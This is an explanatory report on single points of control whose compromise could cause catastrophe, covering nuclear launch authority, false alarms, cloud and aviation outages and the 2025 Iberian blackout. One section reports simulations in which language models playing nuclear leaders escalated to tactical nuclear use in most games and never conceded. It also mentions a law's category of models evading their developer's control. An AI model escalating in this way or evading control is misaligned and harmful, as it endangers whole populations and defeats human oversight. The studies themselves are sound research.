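# Single points of control whose compromise could cause rapid, large-scale catastrophe

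## What a single point of control is and how harm grows from it

A single point of control is a person, organisation, credential or machine whose instructions many other parts carry out without an independent check. When one lift breaks down, the people in that building take the stairs until a mechanic comes. But manufacturers now connect lifts to networks. KONE's *Elevators and escalators just got safer* describes lifts that engineers can update remotely, with fewer visits, and a new international standard for the cybersecurity of such lifts. In a hypothetical case where a maker sent one faulty instruction to every lift it had connected, lifts would stop within the hour in thousands of buildings, including hospitals, and there would be far too few mechanics to fix them. The technical fault could be as small as the one that stopped a single lift, but it would do more harm because so many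 machines act on the same source.

Single points of control exist in nuclear command, electricity grids, software updates and encryption. A few companies supply most of the world's synthetic DNA and advanced chips. A great many people rely on the same few artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI systems may eventually let a few people direct work that once needed the cooperation of many.

### Points of failure, points of control and chokepoints

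Engineers use the term "single point of failure" for a part whose loss stops the whole system from working. The only bridge to an island is an example, because traffic stops if it falls. The bridge doesn't control other parts of the system, so it can harm the system only by failing.

A point of control, unlike a point of failure, can do harm while it is working properly. On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and, at 8:07 a.m., sent the whole state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 13 minutes to post its first authoritative denial on social media, and the confusion lasted 38 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The officer was a point of control but not a point of failure, because someone else would have covered the shift on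 a day off. An official of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the sender was the only person who believed the attack was real, so requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. The agency has since required two credentialed officers to validate every alert and test, MPR News (2018) reported.

A chokepoint is one of a few places through which nearly all of some flow (power, data, goods, orders) must pass. Suppose a country imports its grain through three ports. Losing one would hurt, but the other two could take some of its ships, so no port is a single point of failure. A harbour master also commands no one outside the harbour. The ports are still chokepoints, which helps defenders as well as attackers, because inspectors at three places can see almost all the grain.

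### Compromise, with or without an attacker

Compromise means loss of proper control over a point, whether through attack, error, coercion or abuse by its rightful holder. People tend to suspect an attack first, even when the cause is an error. In 2023 an outage in the system that warns US pilots of hazards stopped departures across the country and raised fears of a cyberattack. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

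The broad definition matters because the most common safeguard, a password or identity check, works only against outsiders. It verifies who is giving an instruction but not whether the instruction is a good one, so a technician who is tired, blackmailed or vengeful will pass it. An independent check of the instruction itself can catch a bad instruction in all three cases.

Whether a compromise is deliberate or accidental matters for prevention. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, separate accidents, which call for failsafe designs and careful routines, from malicious acts, which call for work against extremism. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise matches misuse with customer checks and stronger security, and accidents with failure analysis and clearer accountability. The distinction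 matters less once a bad instruction has been sent, because the machines that receive it will carry it out either way. It still matters somewhat, because an attacker can pick the worst moment and also target the repair crews' tools, while an accident does either only by bad luck.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic harm here means mass death or damage on a national or global scale. Those who need a number choose very different ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, sets a fairly low bar. It speaks of catastrophic risk where a developer's work with such a model could foreseeably and materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also be of a listed type. The model must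 have

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 is a legislative choice. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set it at 100. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Some abuses by a rightful holder may be legal, so the law does not cover every such abuse.

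Chin's threshold is far higher: several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Three million deaths would be 60,000 times the Californian figure. Stricter still is the notion of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example, and for extinction Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability as a product,

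p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a given danger causes a catastrophe at all, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. With an invented value of one in ten for each, p is one in a thousand. A single point of control bears mostly on g, because it can carry a local fault everywhere at once. It does much less to e. Some people live in isolation for months at a time or have years of stored food, and no update or launch order has to reach them. So a point can be catastrophic by any ordinary standard and still pose little risk of extinction.

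### Five ways harm grows

Harm can grow from a single point of control through broadcast, shared weakness, cascade, contagion or supply cut. This division is the report's own, made because a defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

In a **broadcast**, one instruction reaches many recipients at once. An accidental broadcast caused an outage at Google on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, its engineers had added a feature to the software that checks customers' quotas, releasing it region by region. The faulty part of the code never ran during that release, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. When that change came, it contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). Google had staged the release of the code but not of the data that triggered the fault. TechRadar's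 *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* lists Gmail, Google Docs, Spotify and some services of the internet company Cloudflare among those affected.

A **shared weakness** is one flaw or method that works against every copy of a common component. A burglar who learns to open one model of lock can open every lock of that model. The burglar still has to visit each door, but has to work out the method only once. No one sends the locks an instruction, so recalling a message cannot stop the break-ins. Owners can protect themselves only by repairing or replacing the locks, or by having bought different models in the first place.

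In a **cascade**, each part that fails overloads or disables others connected to it. The US ground stop of 13 November 2026 began at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician of the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. A fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from being set up properly. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician forced the change through, and that a storm of signals on a backup copper line then flooded the network. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* puts the rate at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the older equipment could handle. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres. The FAA held flights on the ground from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m., while controllers used the radios and radar feeds that still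 worked to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air.

L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). A second new router, in Texas, had also malfunctioned. If that is right, the cascade started from a shared weakness. The response fits this explanation, since the company blocked traffic from both sites and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Real events often combine the five ways like this.

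In **contagion**, each affected unit infects others, as in an epidemic or the spread of a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). Unlike a cascade, contagion doesn't require anything to overload, so a network with plenty of spare capacity can resist a cascade and still spread an infection quickly.

A **supply cut** takes away something that many users cannot soon replace, so stocks and second suppliers have to be in place beforehand. The harm often starts late. If every hospital in a country holds 30 days' stock of a drug that only one factory makes, a fire at the factory hurts no patients for a month, then hurts patients across the country at about the same time.

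Other authors classify these dangers differently. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues distinguish spread through natural systems such as air and water, spread through human networks, and spread by replicators such as germs, computer worms or ideas. Their scheme also has to cover asteroids and volcanoes, which have no point of control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort dangers by how much they grow at each step. A danger has "leverage" if it grows enormously in a few steps and is "cascading" if it grows moderately at each of many steps, so their cascading dangers include epidemics, which this report counts as contagion. They expect leverage mostly in technical and social systems that people designed to concentrate power or control. They argue that such systems give responders few chances to step in, but that blocking even one step achieves a great deal.

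### What delay costs

The way harm grows matters to anyone planning a response. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad software update reaches 100,000 machines a minute. If engineers need ten minutes to notice and stop it, it reaches a million machines; if they need twenty, it reaches two million. In this case, each minute of delay adds the same amount of harm.

If an infection doubles every three hours, the number of infected machines after t hours is the starting number times 2^(t/3). Defenders who act after 12 hours face four doublings, or 16 times the starting number, while those who act after 24 hours face eight doublings, or 256 times, so far more damage occurs in the second 12 hours than in the first. Slowing the spread also helps, provided something can eventually end it. If the doubling time rises to six hours, defenders who act after 24 hours face only 16 times the starting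 number.

A broadcast can be worse than contagion because it leaves less time to respond. In a fleet of one million machines, the broadcast reaches every machine in ten minutes, so a team that needs eleven is too late. An infection that starts from 100 machines needs about 40 hours to reach a million. Google's engineers began work on the June 2025 outage within two minutes, but the bad data had spread worldwide in seconds. A check against a broadcast therefore usually belongs before sending, or in a deliberate delay between one group of recipients and the next. With contagion, early detection can still save most of the machines, and network models can help determine which ones to protect first.

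### Four conditions that make a point dangerous

Most points of control, such as a head teacher's ability to close a school with one message, are fairly harmless. A point becomes dangerous when four conditions hold at once: its reach is wide, no independent check stands between an instruction and its effect, harm spreads faster than anyone can respond, and recovery is slow.

Suppose a lift maker has a million connected lifts (all the numbers here are invented). One engineer's account can install new control software in every lift overnight. A faulty version ruins the circuit board that runs the lift, and the only factory that makes these boards produces 2,000 a week. Replacing them all would take 500 weeks, nearly ten years.

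If the account covered only the 500 lifts of one town, residents would have a miserable few weeks, and the factory would make the boards in two days.

The maker could instead require an independent check, in which a second engineer, with a separate account and a test lift, must approve each version before it goes out. A harmful version would then disable only the test lift, and the other million would keep running. This works only if the second engineer can refuse and does not depend on the first one's information. If both trust the same wrong test report, their two approvals amount to one check.

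Slowing the installation would also limit the harm. If it takes 30 days, about 33,000 lifts receive the new version on the first day. If complaints then lead the company to stop the installation, the factory needs about 17 weeks to make the boards, which is still a bad outcome but a far smaller one.

Finally, suppose recovery is quick because each lift keeps its old software and switches back to it. A million lifts stop, and some people are harmed while they are stuck or while an ambulance crew takes the stairs, but the lifts are running again within an hour.

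Three of the four conditions resemble features of systemic risk in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The features Chin cites from the code include significant impact, high velocity and difficulty of reversal. The fourth condition, a missing check, has no obvious counterpart among them, although it is often the easiest to fix. Hawaii fixed it by adding a second officer.

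The Hawaii alert, the Google outage and the ground stop each had wide reach, a missing check and harm that spread faster than people could respond. All three ended within hours, which is largely why they were scares and disruptions instead of catastrophes. But restoring a system does not always restore what was lost. A grid operator may restore power in a day but cannot bring back a patient who died during the outage, and no recovery is possible from an instruction whose first effect is mass death.

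## The order to launch nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and the order needs no agreement from the cabinet, Congress or the military. This power, known as sole authority, covers a stockpile of nearly 4,000 weapons. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* attributes it mostly to policy tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

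The president's sole authority began as a safeguard. In 1945 military leaders and the secretary of war drafted and approved the order to bomb Japan with little involvement from President Harry Truman. That August Truman took control of any further use of the bomb. Nuclear weapons had no locks yet, so reserving the decision for one civilian was about the only way to keep a general from using one without permission. The National Security Council made the president's control formal policy in 1948.

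### From the first warning to the launch

Suppose Russia fires missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations send the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado; to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM judge how likely the attack is to be real. If the teams are confident enough, officers set up a conference call and bring in increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably connect the president immediately.

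Ground radars can pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Comparing their data is a standard part of attack assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But a president under pressure may decide before the radar data arrive.

On the call, advisers describe the attack and the president's options. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one if there is time, or wait. To give an order, the president proves their identity to the command centre with a code on a card, the "biscuit". The centre then sends the crews an encrypted Emergency Action Message. It is reportedly about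 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.

All this can take as little as a minute after the president gives the order. The crews compare the message with codes from their own safes and, if they match, prepare to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who put the delay at two minutes for missiles in silos and 15 for those on submarines. Blair also said there is no way to reverse the order. Once the missiles are in the air, nobody can recall or disarm them.

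A missile launched from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the US coast would take half that. Of the 30 minutes, waiting for radar data takes ten, and sending the order and launching the silo missiles takes about three. That leaves about 17 minutes to assess the data, reach the president, explain the options and decide. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten of those minutes. Ronald Reagan, who thought he would have six, asked in a memoir how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

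The deadline matters only if the president wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land. Missiles in silos may not survive an attack, while submarines at sea probably would. Much of the argument about reform depends on this difference.

### What the codes check

Like any password, the president's code verifies who is giving the order, not whether the order is wise. A president reacting to a false alarm would use the same code as in a real attack, and the crews would receive an equally valid message.

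Designers of nuclear command systems try to meet a requirement known as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because every lock added to prevent an unauthorised launch can also jam in a war and block an authorised one.

In the 1950s the United States leaned towards "always". It had almost no early warning and poor communications, so President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they came under major attack and could not reach the president in time. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders from 1957 to 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Lyndon Johnson changed those orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last formal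 advance permission seems to have ended in 1992, but submarine crews still had the technical means to launch without contact with their superiors until 1997.

Backups now protect the ability to launch whenever the president orders it. If an attack destroys the Pentagon's command centre, a converted Boeing 747 can take over. Another aircraft backs up STRATCOM's command centre, and its crew can pass on the president's order or launch the silo missiles directly.

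Preventing unauthorized use depends on locks and on people working in pairs. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its launch controls. A missile launch takes two officers turning keys at the same moment, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people.

Each squadron of 50 silo missiles has five crews of two officers, and "votes" from any two crews are enough to launch. This makes sense if an attack might kill some of the crews, but it also means that three crews could refuse an authorised order without stopping the launch. The officers would have little basis for doubting the order anyway, since they sit underground and the message does not explain why the president gave it.

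The people who could question an order are the senior officers at the command centre and the STRATCOM commander, who can see the warning data. Military law requires them to refuse an illegal order. C. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called outside a crisis, the right response would be to ask for more information, not to say "no". There would be time to ask because no missiles would be on their way. The Congressional Research Service also expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

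But a lawful order can still be terrible. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that kills seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate, and so legal, if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. He worries less about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day than about one who is erratic during a war, when legal justifications are easier to find.

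Officials have twice improvised checks on a president's power to order a launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to seek approval from him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked to be called if Trump ordered a launch. Neither instruction bound anyone in the launch chain, and neither man had clear power to stop an order.

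### False alarms

An authorised order can also be a mistake if it is based on a false warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, found no sign of a launch and established that the alarm was false in under ten minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off by then.

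On 3 June 1980, displays showed two incoming missiles, then 220, and the number kept changing. A faulty chip in a communications device was putting twos where there should have been zeros. Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes duty officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault caused another false alarm three days later, before technicians traced it to the chip.

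In both of these cases the sensors were working, and the error arose between the sensors and the screens. On 26 September 1983 the error came from a Soviet warning satellite system itself, which reported five US missiles, apparently after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and did not report an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that a report could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation immediately. Petrov later said that 23 minutes passed before it was clear that no missiles were coming.

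On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise off the Norwegian coast and thought it might be a missile from a US submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not been passed on to the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers concluded, after several minutes of tracking, that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

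A launch notice that reaches the right people would prevent an alarm like the one in 1995 and costs almost nothing, but countries still have trouble agreeing to give one. The United States has proposed that the five long-established nuclear powers notify each other of missile launches, but they had not agreed by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In July, China reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine missile test. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February. On 19 November, the US, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

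Critics of rapid launch argue that acting on any of the US warnings within the 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. All four alarms ended safely, which supports the defenders, but four cases are limited evidence. Even if each alarm had carried a one-in-four chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all four would have been about 32% (0.75^4). The false alarms also came when the two sides were not at war with each other, and the same data would look much more believable in wartime.

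The "always" half failed in part on 23 October 2010, when crews at a US base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 silo missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card. The missiles stayed locked, so there was little danger of an unauthorised launch, and the Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. In a crisis, though, commanders might have wondered whether an enemy had cut the link.

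### The Soviet alternative

The Soviet Union also feared losing contact, particularly after an attack that killed its leaders, so it built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic system that Schwartz and Horowitz say may still be active in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

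Perimeter can be seen as a way to give leaders more time to decide, since a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow an attack has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Its trigger was also stricter than a satellite alarm, because it required actual explosions as well as a lost communications link. A communications failure like the one in Wyoming would not have been enough to set it off.

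The drawback is that, at the worst moment, the decision falls to someone nobody chose to make it, who may know very little about what has happened. The American standing orders of 1957 to 1968 had much the same flaw. If the sensors and the link had failed at the same time, the person in the bunker would have been the last check on a launch.

### Whether one person should decide

One argument for giving the president sole authority is speed. To be deterred from a surprise attack, an enemy has to believe that the United States could respond, and a committee might not reach a decision before the warheads landed. Sole authority also makes clear to officers whose order counts, and it leaves the decision to an elected official rather than a general.

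Critics object that the system leaves such a grave decision to one person, who may be ill, drunk, badly informed or panicking, and who has only a few minutes to make it. Knight-Boyle cites a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the arrangement.

Almost nobody wants to require a vote in Congress when the country is already under nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service reports agreement that the president would have no time to consult Congress in that situation. The dispute is mainly about first use, meaning a nuclear strike before the other side has used nuclear weapons. The United States has never ruled out first use.

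One bill, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require Congress to approve a first strike. Its supporters argue that a first strike is obviously an act of war, and the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Knight-Boyle replies that first use and retaliation are harder to distinguish than they seem, that presidents often use force without Congress's approval, and that the bill could unconstitutionally limit a commander-in-chief in a war already under way. These objections are serious in wartime but weaker against a peacetime rule, because a president planning an unprovoked strike would have time to ask Congress. Other bills would declare a policy of no first use, or require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress has not declared war.

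A second group of proposals would require officials other than the president to certify a launch order. Representative Scott Peters wants the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Knight-Boyle objects that deciding whether the exception applied could cause delay and confusion, and that the plan would in effect give unelected officials a veto.

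The veto objection is weaker than it sounds. The current system already relies on unelected officers to refuse an illegal order, and Betts and Waxman complain that it does so without clear legal backing. Requiring a formal certificate would at least make clear whose job it is to object.

A two-person rule that also covers retaliation is harder to defend. The second person might be dead, unreachable or opposed to the launch, so a rule that prevents some wrongful launches could also block a justified one. If the president appoints that person, as with the defence secretary, the check may not be very independent.

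William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would keep the president's authority unchanged but reduce the time pressure. They propose taking silo missiles off alert and ending the option to launch them on warning, arguing that deterrence does not require an immediate response. Weaver objects that the guidance systems of the current Minuteman missiles run all the time, and some fail to restart after technicians switch them off. Weaver also argues that if both the United States and Russia took their missiles off alert, each might race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have an incentive to strike first.

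Both problems come from switching the missiles off. A president could avoid both by leaving the missiles on and adopting a policy of not firing them on warning alone, but the next president could drop that policy in a day. Weaver also argues that launch on warning matters only in a surprise attack, because in a crisis the United States would already have sent more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. Knight-Boyle answers that an adversary might see those preparations as a threat, and that they could raise the risk of an accident.

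The political scientist Peter Feaver suggests better missile defences, which would let a president wait while interceptors dealt with the attack. But stopping a large attack is very difficult, and an adversary can respond by building more missiles. Russia and China both cite US defences as a reason for their new weapons. Better communications and regular testing for cyber weaknesses have fewer opponents, though modern equipment brings its own risks, since older nuclear command systems were hard to hack partly because they weren't connected to the internet.

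Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet found an alternative with acceptable drawbacks, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the risk. This seems too pessimistic about the smaller reforms. A check on peacetime first use would not address false alarms, but it also would not reduce the time a president has to respond to an attack.

### AI in warning and advice

US policy is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that people remain involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act adds a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checking messages from commanders and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out an order. Neither policy rules out using AI for warning or planning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command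 would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Congressional Research Service.

Other countries have made similar promises. China and the United States jointly affirmed the need for human control in 2024, although the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether either has acted on this. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having promised human control in some form. Earlier that year, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had made no such pledge.

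Many experts think that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without questioning it. Petrov doubted the machine, but a successor might trust a more impressive one with a good record. The undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration* reports evidence of this bias among people given an AI adviser in a simulated crisis like Petrov's. Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine-learning systems are hard to interpret and that there is very little real data on nuclear war to train them with. A president with ten minutes to decide would still be in the loop, but may have no way to check a threat assessment and a list of options that AI helped to produce.

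Simulations offer some evidence of what such an adviser might recommend. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes, meaning attacks on the enemy's homeland. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

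All-out war was much rarer, happening three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which a random "accident" built into the game then escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Time limits seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

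Jensen and colleagues got a very different result. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Payne's models played to win against an opponent over many turns, while those in the benchmark answered a single question without an opponent. The studies also tested mostly different models, and developers have since released newer ones. So neither 95% nor 2% is a good estimate of what a real adviser would do.

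The benchmark's results on consistency may matter more for a president. When the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asks once, with only minutes to decide, would not know whether asking again would bring a different answer. Answers also varied by country, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the decision-maker represented North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

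A government might also remove the human from the launch decision on purpose, to make its threats more believable. Threatening a nuclear-armed country credibly is difficult because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but that would not deter a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

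In the first survey, of 800 members of the British public, respondents put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and were more reluctant to defy it. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in reluctance was no longer statistically significant.

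The researchers then showed both versions to 117 British members of Parliament. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both cases, but they were about nine percentage points less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

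The scenario makes the threat unusually convincing, because British and US intelligence confirm that the system is switched on. In a real crisis, opponents would know that a government might be bluffing. Even so, a leader could be tempted by such a system without being certain that it would work. Schwartz and Horowitz advise governments not to build these systems, but to prepare for adversaries who might.

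## Electricity grids

An electricity grid can collapse without anyone giving an order. Power stations and customers depend on each other so closely that a fault in one province can black out a whole country in under two minutes. The automatic devices that protect a grid's equipment can spread the fault, as they did in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Europe's large generators turn in step, producing current that alternates at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. If customers draw more power than the power stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, so a shortage in one country lowers it in all the others, and distant power stations can help cover the shortage.

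Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, varies more from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, and equipment nearby has to absorb it because reactive power travels poorly over long distances. Power stations can do this, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high. Long high-voltage lines add reactive power when they carry little current, so the voltage tends to rise at those times.

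Relays automatically disconnect a line, transformer or power station if its voltage, current or frequency passes a set limit. This protects the owner's equipment, since an undamaged transformer can be reconnected within hours but a new one may take years to arrive. The rest of the grid, however, then has to operate without the disconnected equipment. In the more familiar kind of cascade, a line disconnects, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and some of those overload and disconnect too, as in Italy in 2003. The Iberian cascade spread through voltage instead. Each power station that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other stations until their relays disconnected them too.

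### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

More than 50 million people lost power in Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years, which was also the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) recounts the collapse to the second.

The trouble began about half an hour earlier, when power started to swing back and forth across the grid, first mainly within Iberia and then between large regions of Europe. Spanish and French operators responded by reducing Spain's exports and connecting more lines. This reduced the swings but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was still within its limits.

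| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorb less reactive power. The voltage rises. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
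| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops carrying power, and the Iberian grid collapses. |

The three large disconnections add up to 2,010 MW. Smaller wind and solar units, many of them on rooftops, probably account for most of a further 525 MW. The total is about a tenth of what Spain was using at the time, but the collapse cut off all demand in both countries, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. No power station in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, so the fault that cut Portugal's power had developed entirely in Spain.

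Trains, traffic lights and telephone networks failed across much of the Iberian Peninsula. Power took up to 12 hours to return in parts of Portugal and up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

### Many causes and no single one

The panel concluded that several weaknesses had combined to bring down the grid and that none would have done so alone. Most concerned what was absorbing reactive power and how quickly it could absorb more.

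Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write the relationship as

Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

where P is the plant's output, Q the reactive power it absorbs and pf its power factor, the setting that fixes the ratio between them. At a power factor of 0.98, Q is about a fifth of P. So when the large plants reduced their output by 500 MW, they also stopped absorbing about 100 units of reactive power (megavolt-amperes reactive, or MVAr), just as the voltage was rising. The Granada disconnection removed another 165. A plant that controls voltage actively would have absorbed more as the voltage rose. Spain's renewable plants could have done this, but nobody required them to, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the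 UK Energy Research Centre. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had asked for a change in the rules and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but several large ones absorbed the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. Shunt reactors could also have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. Operators had no time to decide to reconnect them and then switch them by hand.

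Spain's voltage limits also left very little room for error. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435. Its power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the gap between the highest permitted voltage and a mass disconnection was at most 5 kV and sometimes zero.

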